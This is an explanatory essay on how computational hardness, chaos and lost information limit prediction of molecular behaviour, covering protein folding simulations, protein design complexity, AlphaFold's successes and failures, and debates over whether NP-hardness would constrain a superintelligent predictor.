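The algorithm also needs a description of the starting state, which matters because an unusual enough state might already contain the answer to a hard problem. If a fast natural process produced the state, a computer can simulate that process too. Aaronson considered the extreme case of a state that depends only on the size of the problem and might take exponentially long to prepare. Even with such a state, a quantum computer could not solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time unless it exploited their structure.

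### Typical outcomes and exact trajectories

A simulation can estimate how often each outcome occurs, but it can't predict exactly where every atom will go. Suppose a small difference between two starting arrangements doubles every picosecond, which is plausible for a liquid. Over a microsecond it doubles a million times, so an exact forecast needs about a million extra binary digits for each starting position. A computer could handle numbers that long in polynomial time, but nobody could measure the positions that precisely. An ångström (about the width of an atom) halved 83 times is shorter than the Planck length, and quantum uncertainty blurs the positions long before that.

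Broersma and colleagues report a related conjecture by Edwin Beggs and others, that the time needed to read the $n$th binary digit of any physical quantity grows at least exponentially with $n$. We therefore lack the information to predict a molecule's exact path, whether or not P equals NP. Even two copies of a protein in the same test tube collide with different water molecules and so fold along different paths, though usually into the same shape.

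Estimating a probability near one half to within about one percentage point takes around 2,500 independent runs. A quantum computer can need fewer, because the number of repetitions in quantum amplitude estimation grows as $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. An outcome that occurs once in a trillion runs would almost certainly not appear in a sample of 2,500. Predicting it requires either a method that targets rare events or far more runs.

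### What it costs to follow every atom

Most simulations of proteins avoid the quantum problem by treating atoms as classical particles. In molecular dynamics, a computer calculates the force on each atom from a formula called a force field, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats. The steps have to be short enough to follow the vibration of chemical bonds, so a typical step covers 2 femtoseconds, or $2\times10^{-15}$ seconds. A millisecond then takes

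$$\frac{10^{-3}}{2\times10^{-15}}=5\times10^{11}\text{ steps}.$$

The textbook version of Levinthal's count gives $5\times10^{47}$ conformations for a chain of 100 residues. A simulation of folding takes many steps, but far fewer than that, because it visits only the conformations along one path.

Extra processors can share the work within each step, but a step can't start until the previous one finishes. To simulate a millisecond in 100 days, a computer has to finish a step every 17 microseconds. At that speed, simulating a protein that folds in one second would take about 270 years. Alpha-lytic protease without its pro region has a folding half-time of about 1,800 years, and simulating one half-time would take about $3\times10^{25}$ steps.

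In 2010 Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues noted in *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* that simulations had been too short to show many of the movements that matter in biology. Their company, D. E. Shaw Research, built a supercomputer called Anton solely to run molecular dynamics simulations. Shaw, Dror and colleagues describe it in *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*.

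*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen et al., 2011) used Anton to simulate 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 residues, with all the surrounding water molecules and the same force field throughout. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond at a temperature close to the protein's melting point, so the chain repeatedly folded and unfolded. More than 400 of these transitions occurred in about 8 milliseconds of simulated time, or $4\times10^{12}$ steps of 2 femtoseconds. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the most typical folded structure was within 2 ångströms of the experimental one, on average over the chain.

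The simulations started from the laws of motion and an approximate energy formula. They did not search for a minimum or take the native structures as input. Their success is direct evidence that prediction can work without minimisation, at least for proteins that fold unusually fast. None of the 12 proteins had a folding barrier higher than 4.5 times the thermal energy, $k_BT$.

The native state of one protein, the Engrailed homeodomain, was unstable under the simulation's force field, so the researchers used a variant with the same overall structure. The three least accurate structures were all bundles of three helices. This suggests a small error in the force field, which more computing time would not correct.

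A simulation can also predict something about the route a protein takes as it folds. No two transitions were identical in detail, but most proteins had only two or three distinct pathways. In 9 of the 11 proteins compared, the pathways shared more than 60% of their native contacts at any stage. The other two proteins each had two clearly different routes. One was a variant of protein G, a bacterial protein with two hairpins. In laboratory experiments, one hairpin forms first in the natural protein and the other forms first in a redesigned version. The simulated sequence was intermediate between these two, and either hairpin could form first.

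Larger systems are still out of reach. *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules* describes simulating entire cells as a future aim that will require more precise models and faster computers.

### What cooling can find

The force field in a protein simulation approximates the effects of the electrons. When quantum effects are too important for this approximation to work, prediction may be hard for ordinary computers even if it is easy for quantum ones. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local minima in quantum systems*, proved a result of this kind about cooling.

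Finding the ground state of a general quantum system is QMA-hard, so if quantum computers can simulate nature, cooling can't always reach the ground state. Chen and colleagues therefore asked how hard it is to find a local minimum, which they define as a state whose energy does not fall under any small disturbance from a cold environment, or bath. They assume that the bath interacts only weakly with the system and that its effect does not depend on earlier interactions.

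The difficulty of finding a local minimum depends heavily on the type of disturbance. Chen and colleagues also considered small reversible operations, like those in a quantum circuit. A randomly chosen state is almost always an approximate local minimum under these operations, because they hardly change its energy. An ordinary computer can then solve the problem trivially by describing a completely random state. Contact with a cold bath is irreversible, and it can lower the energy of states that are local minima under small reversible operations.

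The quantum algorithm can start from any state. In each round, it calculates how each kind of contact with the bath would change the energy, then applies a small amount of those that lower it. Each round lowers the energy by at least a certain amount, so the algorithm stops after polynomially many rounds. Its running time is polynomial in the number of qubits, two properties of the bath, and $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest slope of the energy that still counts as flat.

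Because of the tolerance $\epsilon$, this doesn't conflict with the evidence that local minima of classical spin glasses can be hard to find. In the hardest magnets, descent takes exponentially many flips because most flips barely lower the energy. An algorithm that may ignore such small decreases can stop early. It also doesn't have to find a stable minimum of the kind Huang and Sellke studied, in which every flip raises the energy by at least a fixed amount.

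To prove that the problem is hard for ordinary computers, Chen and colleagues encoded an entire quantum computation in the ground state of a flat lattice of qubits. The ground state is a superposition of every stage of the computation, each labeled with its position in the sequence. They showed that every approximate local minimum of this system is close to the ground state, so its energy landscape is shaped like a bowl. An ordinary computer that could find a local minimum in polynomial time, or just predict the result of measuring one qubit in it, could therefore reproduce the result of any efficient quantum computation in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

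QMA-hard systems have a very different energy landscape. Their ground state encodes a solution that a checking procedure accepts, and each rejected candidate can create its own local minimum. A system being cooled is likely to get stuck in one of these minima for a long time.

The theorem concerns specially built systems, and it requires a colder bath for longer encoded computations. Chen and colleagues left open whether a fixed low temperature would be enough. They also point out that many real materials relax to their ground states, perhaps because these materials have no other local minima. The result shows that predicting the outcome of cooling can be beyond ordinary computers, but it doesn't show that this is usually the case.

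Predicting which local minimum a system will reach also differs from finding any local minimum. The active and inactive forms of PAI-1 are both at local energy minima, so an algorithm that returned either one would have found a minimum. To predict which form appears first, it would have to follow the chain from its actual starting point.

### Choosing a sequence for a shape

Design starts from a wanted shape and looks for a sequence that folds into it. The usual method keeps the backbone fixed and chooses an amino acid $a_i$ for each position $i$, together with the orientation of its side chain, to minimise

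$$E=\sum_iE_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}E_{ij}(a_i,a_j).$$

The first sum gives each amino acid's energy in its position, and the second adds the interactions between pairs. With twenty amino acids and 100 positions, there are $20^{100}$ sequences, or about $10^{130}$.

Pierce and Winfree (2002), in *Protein Design is NP-hard*, proved that this problem is NP-hard. A comparison with magnets shows why. If each position has only two candidates, the choices act like up and down spins, and the pair energies can match any set of couplings between spins. A fast algorithm for choosing sequences would therefore also find the ground state of any spin glass.

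The energy function is part of the instance, as in some of the early folding proofs. Winfree, in *Erik's Molecular Computation*, defends this as common practice, since the target backbone determines the energies. He adds that algorithms may do better by exploiting specific properties of real proteins. Using a single processor core, exact solvers have found provably optimal answers to complete redesign problems with up to $10^{234}$ combinations of sequence and side-chain orientation.

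Small changes to a problem can also change how hard it is. Hart's *On the computational complexity of sequence design problems* studies two versions of the problem of choosing a protein-like sequence for a given structure. The "canonical" version, which fixes the amount of each type of amino acid in advance, is intractable. The "grand canonical" version lets the amounts vary, and the paper gives an efficient exact algorithm for it.

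A sequence with low energy in the target shape may have even lower energy in another. In the 1995 blind test, nearly all the designed HP chains had lower-energy folds than the intended ones. To guarantee that the target is the ground state, a designer has to rule out every other shape, which means solving a new minimisation problem for each candidate sequence. This strict version of design belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and may be harder than anything in NP. But a designer who only needs the chain to reach the target and stay there can check a candidate by simulating it or making it in the laboratory.

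*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) gave a more general reason why design might be easier than predicting the shapes of natural proteins. A scientist has to explain whatever proteins exist, while an engineer can choose ones that are easy to understand. There are about $10^{1300}$ possible sequences for a protein of 1,000 amino acids. Even if only one in $10^{700}$ folded predictably, an engineer would have about $10^{600}$ to choose from.

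Drexler also argued that natural proteins are harder to predict than they need to be. Random mutations tend to make a protein less stable or its folding less orderly, and natural selection removes them only once the protein starts to fail. An engineer can instead place charged groups, cross-links and water-repelling groups where they strongly favour the intended shape.

Easy sequences are numerous, but that does not make one easy to find. At one in $10^{700}$, random trial would never succeed, so the designer needs rules for building a predictable protein. The sequence must also do something useful, which reduces the choice further. Drexler's argument still shows that Pierce and Winfree's theorem does not imply that design is impossible. The theorem concerns finding the best sequence for an arbitrary target and arbitrary energies, whereas an engineer can change the target and accept any sequence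 that works.

Later experience supports Drexler. *Protein engineering*, a review of more than 40 years of work, concludes that researchers designed proteins with new and useful properties without first computing all the physical forces and folding pathways. Designers can now test candidates with AlphaFold2, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. *What will be the future of computational biology for macromolecules* reports that if the network predicts the intended shape from the designed sequence alone, the protein is likely to fold that way in the laboratory.

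### Working backwards to the past

The basic laws of mechanics can be applied forward or backward in time. Given a complete description of the present, including every water molecule and all the heat that has escaped, a computer could calculate the past with about as much computation as the future. But observers see only part of the present, such as the shape of a folded protein, and have to find a starting state that would have produced what they see.

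Sometimes no amount of computation can recover a molecule's starting state from its final state. In Anfinsen's experiment, ribonuclease molecules with many different wrong cross-links all became the same native enzyme. No one can tell from the native enzyme alone which links a particular molecule started with, because that information has passed into the motions of the surrounding liquid.

In other cases the present state determines the past, but computing that past is hard. A one-way function is a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse for almost all results. Multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers takes about a million single-digit multiplications by the school method. The product determines the two primes, yet no published algorithm for ordinary computers recovers them in polynomial time. A quantum computer could, but other candidates for one-way functions seem hard to reverse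 even for quantum computers. For an ideal function with a 256-bit output, finding an input that gives a chosen output takes about $2^{256}$ trials on an ordinary computer and about $2^{128}$ steps on a quantum one.

Chemical reaction networks can carry out such calculations, since they can run any program with a small chance of error. A suitable mixture could, for example, multiply two primes encoded in its starting molecules. Simulating the mixture forwards would be easy, but working out what it started with would mean factorising the result. Inferring how a process started can therefore be hard even when the process is fast and its outcome is easy to predict, though this doesn't show that ordinary chemical mixtures behave like one-way functions.

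If the process is fast, classical and deterministic, finding a possible past is no harder than solving problems in NP, because anyone who proposes a past can run it forwards and check whether it gives the observed present. If P equalled NP through a practical algorithm, that search would become easy. Aaronson suggests that we might then "retrace evolution" by finding the smallest circuit that outputs the human genome and studying how it works. Estimating how likely each possible past is can be harder than finding one, because it may require adding up the probabilities of exponentially many alternatives.

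Design and inference both look for an input that leads to a given output, but only a designer can avoid the difficulty in the way Drexler describes. An engineer can accept any sequence that works, and can switch to another target if the first is too hard. Someone reconstructing the past has to explain the present as it is, and a starting state that could have produced it may not be the one that did.

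## The dispute over whether hardness limits a superintelligent predictor

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI with far greater cognitive ability than any human. People have argued, mostly on blogs and forums, about whether NP-hardness would prevent such a system from predicting how molecules behave. Both sides often use protein folding as their example.

### Naam's argument from computational chemistry

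The novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argued that hardness does impose a limit. By the time he wrote, a dollar bought trillions of times as much computing power as when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet it was still hard to predict how proteins fold or how drugs act in the body. Naam attributes this to the computation these problems require, which grows much faster than their size. Nobody solves the exact quantum equations for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods, which are also the least accurate, take time proportional to the square of the system's size. If designing an intelligent machine is similar, each AI that designs its own successor will achieve a smaller improvement than the one before.

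A simple model reproduces Naam's figures. Suppose that designing an AI of intelligence $J$ takes effort proportional to $J^2$, and that an AI of intelligence $I$ can supply effort proportional to $I$ in the time available. If a human team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, then

$$J^2=4I.$$

The first AI builds one with intelligence 2.83, a gain of about 40%. The second builds one with intelligence 3.36, a gain of 19%, and the intelligence of successive AIs approaches 4 without reaching it.

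The ceiling depends heavily on the exponent. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.5 raises the ceiling from 4 to 8, and lowering it to 1.1 raises the ceiling to 2,048. Naam took the square law from chemistry by analogy, and nobody has measured the exponent for designing intelligence. William Hertling's early reply, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which combines several poorly known quantities.

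The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam's argument also assumes fixed resources. If each generation has twice as much hardware as the last, intelligence has no ceiling under the same square law and eventually doubles with every generation. Naam's own example of Intel fits this case of growing hardware better than it fits the model. Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which helped design the next ones. Naam notes that each doubling took roughly the same time, so there was no sudden takeoff. But a constant doubling time means exponential growth, whereas the model levels off after a few generations.

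The argument has another weakness as evidence about molecules, because the square law describes particular algorithms and chemists can often answer the same question with other methods. For alkanes, one standard method takes time roughly proportional to the length of the chain. AlphaFold2 predicts the structures of many proteins without solving any quantum equations.

### Ways round a worst-case theorem

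Gwern's broader reply is that a hardness theorem applies only to someone who needs the exact best answer to every instance of a fixed problem, which hardly anyone needs. The essay lists several ways to avoid these conditions, and some work better for molecules than others.

One option is to settle for good average performance. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, but computers have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. Average cases are not always easy, though. In the spherical model of a random magnet with three-spin interactions, fast algorithms seem to stop about 1.5% short of the minimum energy.

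Another way around hardness is to accept an approximation. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would lose almost nothing by using such a tour, but a nearly minimal energy is of little use to a biologist who wants to know a protein's shape.

Gwern also argues that a powerful agent can obtain thousands or millions of times more computing power. How much this helps depends on the algorithm. If the best available method takes $n^3$ steps, a million times more computing power lets the agent solve instances 100 times larger in the same time. If it takes $2^n$ steps, the same increase adds only about 20 to $n$.

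For engineers, the most useful way around hardness is to change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse owner who marks the floor with lines or barcodes so that robots can always determine their position. Drexler recommends the equivalent for molecules, which is to build proteins whose folding is easy to predict. Changing the problem doesn't help a doctor who needs to know what a patient's mutated protein will do.

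Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued from complexity theory that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who can extend what computers can solve need not fear a lack of work, at least for now. Gwern replies that Go is also computationally hard, yet programs play it far better than any human.

Gwern quotes an earlier passage in which Aaronson argues that, if P ≠ NP, the limitation applies to all classical digital computation and plausibly to human brains as well, so it does not separate people from machines. To surpass us, machines would only need better imperfect methods than the ones we inherited from evolution, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

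This is a good answer to the argument that AI can't overtake people because P ≠ NP. But it only compares AI with people and doesn't establish what either can predict. A machine could be far better than every chemist at finding low-energy shapes and still fail on a chain that encodes a hard instance.

### The LessWrong exchange of 2013

In 2013, people on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, debated whether protein folding is NP-hard. One had suggested that the faster a machine could solve NP-complete problems, apparently including folding, the faster it could improve itself. Another answered that folding cannot be NP-hard, because proteins fold without any new physics and no known physical process solves NP-hard problems.

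Others objected that natural protein folding doesn't require an algorithm that works in the worst case, because only the proteins that exist have to fold, and hard instances may be rare. The defender of the original claim went further, saying that nothing that has physically happened on Earth can have been NP-hard. Someone replied that NP-hardness, read literally, does not apply to individual events.

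That reply is correct. No single folding event can be NP-hard, because for any single instance there is a program that prints the answer in almost no time. The original claim makes more sense as a version of the simulation argument, which concerns predicting what a chain does in a short time. The mistake is to apply that argument to finding the lowest-energy shape, which a real chain may never reach.

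Commenters also discussed design. One pointed out that finding starting conditions that lead to a chosen result could be very hard, and that an AI might need to do this even though nature does not. Another asked why designing a better ribosome should involve any hard instances when evolution had produced the existing one without solving any. A third view was that evolution had solved a weakened version of the design problem, in which anything that works well enough will do, and that an engineer could do the same.

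One suggestion was that folding might, in the worst case, act like a secure hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only practical way to learn an output is to calculate it. Each new protein would then need its own computationally intensive simulation, and an intelligent engineer could do little better than evolution's trial and error.

The reply was that evolution could not have worked if folding behaved like a hash function. Changing one letter of the input to a good hash function flips about half the bits of the output. If the output has 256 bits, the chance that at least 90% of them stay the same is less than $10^{-42}$. If folding were this sensitive, a mutation would almost never produce a slightly better protein, so selection could not improve proteins gradually. The person who had suggested the hash comparison largely accepted this argument.

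It shows that folding is not like a hash function for sequences similar to those of proteins that organisms use. It is weaker evidence about other sequences, because evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

### Whether AlphaFold learned an easy subset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of superintelligence, has argued that AI's success at predicting protein structures was foreseeable. He reasoned that evolution repeatedly found sequences that fold reliably and do something useful, so their energy landscapes must be well behaved, and a machine with enough data should be able to learn how sequences map to shapes.

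A LessWrong user called milanrosko agreed that the success was unsurprising but rejected the reasoning. The user argued that evolution had billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms to work with, so evolution's success does not show that folding is easy in general. Evolution left a small and very regular set of sequences, with only a few thousand families of folds, and AlphaFold learned that set from structures already determined in laboratories.

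Milanrosko compares the trained network to a program with "advice", which in complexity theory means extra information that a program receives in advance and can use on every input of a given length. If a polynomial amount of advice were enough to solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse, as it would if a table of minimum energies existed for an NP-hard ion problem. So training probably can't produce a network of manageable size that finds the minimum for every possible chain as chains get longer. This limit concerns chains of unbounded length, so it does not rule out a network that works for every protein of 300 residues.

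Milanrosko overstates the case in claiming that any method specialised to evolved proteins is guaranteed to fail outside them. If P ≠ NP, a fast method must fail on some instances of an NP-hard problem, but those instances may be very different from evolved proteins. A reader made this objection, saying that the set could be enlarged in many ways for which no theorem shows that the added sequences are hard. Milanrosko answered that the argument rested on variety, not on NP-hardness, because the network's parameters no longer contain enough information to cover the set of sequences as it grows more varied. That may be true, but it doesn't guarantee failure, because only experiments can show how far a particular network generalises.

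Evolution's resources also gave it less of an advantage than milanrosko suggests. Even $10^{50}$ trials would have covered only one in $10^{80}$ of the possible 100-residue sequences. For evolution to succeed with so small a sample, workable sequences must be either fairly common or close to one another. They would be common if the random energy model's estimate that one chain in 15,000 could fold is right. Yudkowsky's inference is therefore reasonable for evolved proteins and similar sequences, but it doesn't extend to arbitrary chains.

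### AlphaFold on natural, designed and altered proteins

AlphaFold2's input is a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are likely to be in contact. The alignment therefore provides evidence about the structure that the sequence alone does not. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that AlphaFold2's structures for natural proteins are often highly accurate. This shows that natural instances are easy to solve with the alignment, but not how hard they would be without it.

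Proteins designed from scratch are a better test because they have no natural relatives to align. AlphaFold2's success in screening such designs shows that it has learned something that applies beyond natural sequences. But designers choose sequences that strongly favour one shape, and they often discard those that the network predicts will fail, so success on the rest doesn't show that the network could predict the structure of a random sequence.

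*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a weakness in AlphaFold 3, whose predicted structures changed little until the researchers had mutated about 40% of the residues. The test included 15 proteins that can switch between two folds, which the researchers mutated at sites where earlier experiments had shown that mutations cause a switch. Up to the 40% threshold, the new predictions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the original ones, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold. The network's confidence scores also stayed high.

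A protein can keep its fold after this many changes, and natural relatives that differ at 40% of their positions usually do. But selection has removed the relatives that no longer work. Arbitrary changes on this scale would probably stop many proteins from folding at all, so a network that had learned the physics of folding should become less confident about sequences changed in this way.

### Proteins with two folds

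Fold-switching proteins normally have two different structures and change from one to the other in response to conditions in the cell. Both structures are kinetically accessible, but prediction programs usually find only the dominant one.

*Evolving concepts of the protein universe* reports that AlphaFold2, run with default settings and limited random sampling of its input sequences, missed 85 of 93 alternative folds. More sampling helps only to a limited extent. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a trial that generated about 300,000 structures for 92 fold-switching proteins but found only 35% of their alternative folds, even though AlphaFold's training data had included all of them.

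The review concludes that AlphaFold2 finds alternative folds by matching its input to whole or partial structures it memorised in training. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* likewise attributes some of these successes to the training set. To test what the network can do without such examples, Bryant and Noé retrained it on data that excluded alternative conformations. The retrained network, CFold, predicted 57% of the alternative conformations correctly. But it consistently failed on fold switchers whose second fold it had not seen, so its successes must have come from other kinds of structural change.

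The claim that memory explains the results is disputed. *Morpheus*, which presents a different method for identifying fold switchers, says there is evidence on both sides. The most successful method based on AlphaFold2 is CF-random, which gives the network random selections of the related sequences. *Large-scale predictions of alternative protein conformations by AlphaFold2-based sequence association* reports that CF-random outperforms earlier methods by using what the network has learned about protein structure, but *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025) says it improves predictions only for certain fold switchers.

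These failures count against the idea that AlphaFold has learned a general law of folding, but they are not evidence that fold switchers are computationally hard. Schafer and Porter used a fairly simple statistical method to examine every known fold switcher for which they could assemble a sufficiently varied alignment. In all of them, they found patterns of paired mutations that corresponded to each of the two folds. *Morpheus* uses short fragments of sequence to classify proteins as fold switchers or not with about 85% accuracy, though it does not predict their shapes. AlphaFold's failures seem to come from its training data and network design, and a better predictor could overcome both limitations without solving an NP-hard problem.

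### Chaos, long computations and lost information

A predictor with unlimited computing power would still face limits that have nothing to do with NP-hardness. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their argument on chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties. If an error doubles every $\tau$ seconds, starts at $\delta$ and becomes unacceptable at $\Delta$, a forecast is good for about

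$$t\approx\tau\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast only by the time the error takes to double ten times. If measurement error limits the forecast, a thousandfold increase in computing power doesn't extend it at all. Heninger and Johnson give the weather as an example. Detailed forecasts are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than guesses based on past climate records.

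Averages, such as the usual final shape of a folding protein, are often predictable despite chaos, but Heninger and Johnson point out that in some systems the averages drift unpredictably, and in others they depend on how the system started. Phosphoglycerate kinase resembles the second kind because it folds on the ribosome but can't refold from a full-length chain.

The length of the calculation is another limit. In *The Structure of Opacity*, rfarell (2025) argues that even a superintelligence with the exact laws of physics would sometimes have to work through a process step by step because no shortcut exists. Part of this follows from a theorem that, for any sufficiently large number of steps $t$, a computer can solve some problems in about $t$ steps but not in $\sqrt t$ steps, whether or not P equals NP. No shortcut can therefore work for every process, but as rfarell acknowledges, this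 doesn't show that any particular natural process lacks one.

rfarell uses chess to suggest that shortcuts are often missing. A neural network that chose its moves without searching ahead reached a blitz rating near 2900 but was still weaker than the program it had learned from, which does search. The result is also evidence that shortcuts can work, since the network replaced an enormous search with a single evaluation and lost only some playing strength, much as AlphaFold replaces a simulation of folding.

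The table compares how these limits would respond to a fast, practical algorithm for NP-complete problems and to better measurement.

| Limit | Example | Would the algorithm help? | Would better measurement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness | Finding the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain | Yes | No |
| Long computation | Following a chain that takes centuries to fold | Probably not | No |
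| Chaos | Following one water molecule for a microsecond | No | Very little |
| Lost information | Naming the wrong cross-links that one ribonuclease molecule started with | No | Only before it refolds |

### Questions about a living cell

Many questions about a cell concern what will happen next, such as how a newly made enzyme will fold or what an antibiotic will do to a bacterium over the next hour. These are forward-simulation problems, so their difficulty comes from the size of the system, the length of time simulated and the measurements needed.

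An *E. coli* cell contains about $10^{11}$ atoms and can divide in 20 minutes, which is $6\times10^{17}$ steps of 2 femtoseconds. To simulate a millisecond in 100 days, a computer must complete each step in 17 microseconds. At that speed, following the cell to its next division would take more than 300,000 years. *Fold-switching proteins* says that molecular dynamics takes too much computation to follow even a single protein from one fold to another unless researchers know both folds in advance.

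A practical predictor would therefore leave out most of the atoms and track only, say, the number of molecules of each kind. Heninger and Johnson explain that a simplified model of a nerve cell, for example, is adequate only if small disturbances inside the cell die away or average out. If the cell amplifies them, the model has to include finer detail, perhaps down to individual proteins.

Bacteria can also amplify small differences. Suppose a cell has ten copies of a protein, and each copy goes to either daughter at random when the cell divides. There is an 11% chance that one daughter gets two copies or fewer. If the protein switches on its own gene, that shortage may determine whether the gene stays on in the daughter cell. A predictor could easily calculate the 11%, but to predict which daughter will get so few copies, it would have to track the random motion of ten molecules.

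Predicting a drug's effect on a person is a larger version of the same problem. According to rfarell, the effect depends on feedback throughout the body, so researchers often have to run a trial and wait for the result. The body carries out the forward simulation during the trial, and a five-year outcome takes five years to observe, however intelligent the predictor. A better predictor could still reduce the number of trials by rejecting bad candidates earlier, and rfarell agrees that much of the present shortage of treatments is due to ordinary unfinished science.

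The goal of a design problem is to find a molecule that does a particular job, such as an enzyme that digests a plastic. A designer has less freedom to avoid hard cases when the molecule has to fit into an existing organism. A drug might have to block one human protein without disturbing thousands of others, and the designer can't replace those proteins with easier ones. The designer also needs a reliable way to check the design. If AlphaFold 3's confidence scores stay high after arbitrary changes to a large share of a protein's residues, a high score alone is not enough, and the designer has to make the molecule and test it.

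Other questions about a cell concern its past, such as which DNA sequence an ancestor had a billion years ago. In the simplest model of DNA change, each letter is equally likely to turn into any of the other three. After an average of $d$ changes at a site, the chance that a descendant has the ancestor's letter there is

$$\frac14+\frac34e^{-4d/3}.$$

At $d=1$ this is 45%. At $d=3$ it is 26.4%, barely better than the 25% from guessing. Combining many descendants can reveal more than a single one, but the number required grows roughly as $e^{8d/3}$. If their lineages had all separated immediately after the ancestor, it would take around 3,000 descendants at $d=3$ and nine million at $d=6$. Real lineages share much of their history, so each adds less information, and many died out without leaving any DNA. More computing power can make better use of the surviving sequences, but it can't recover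 the lost ones.
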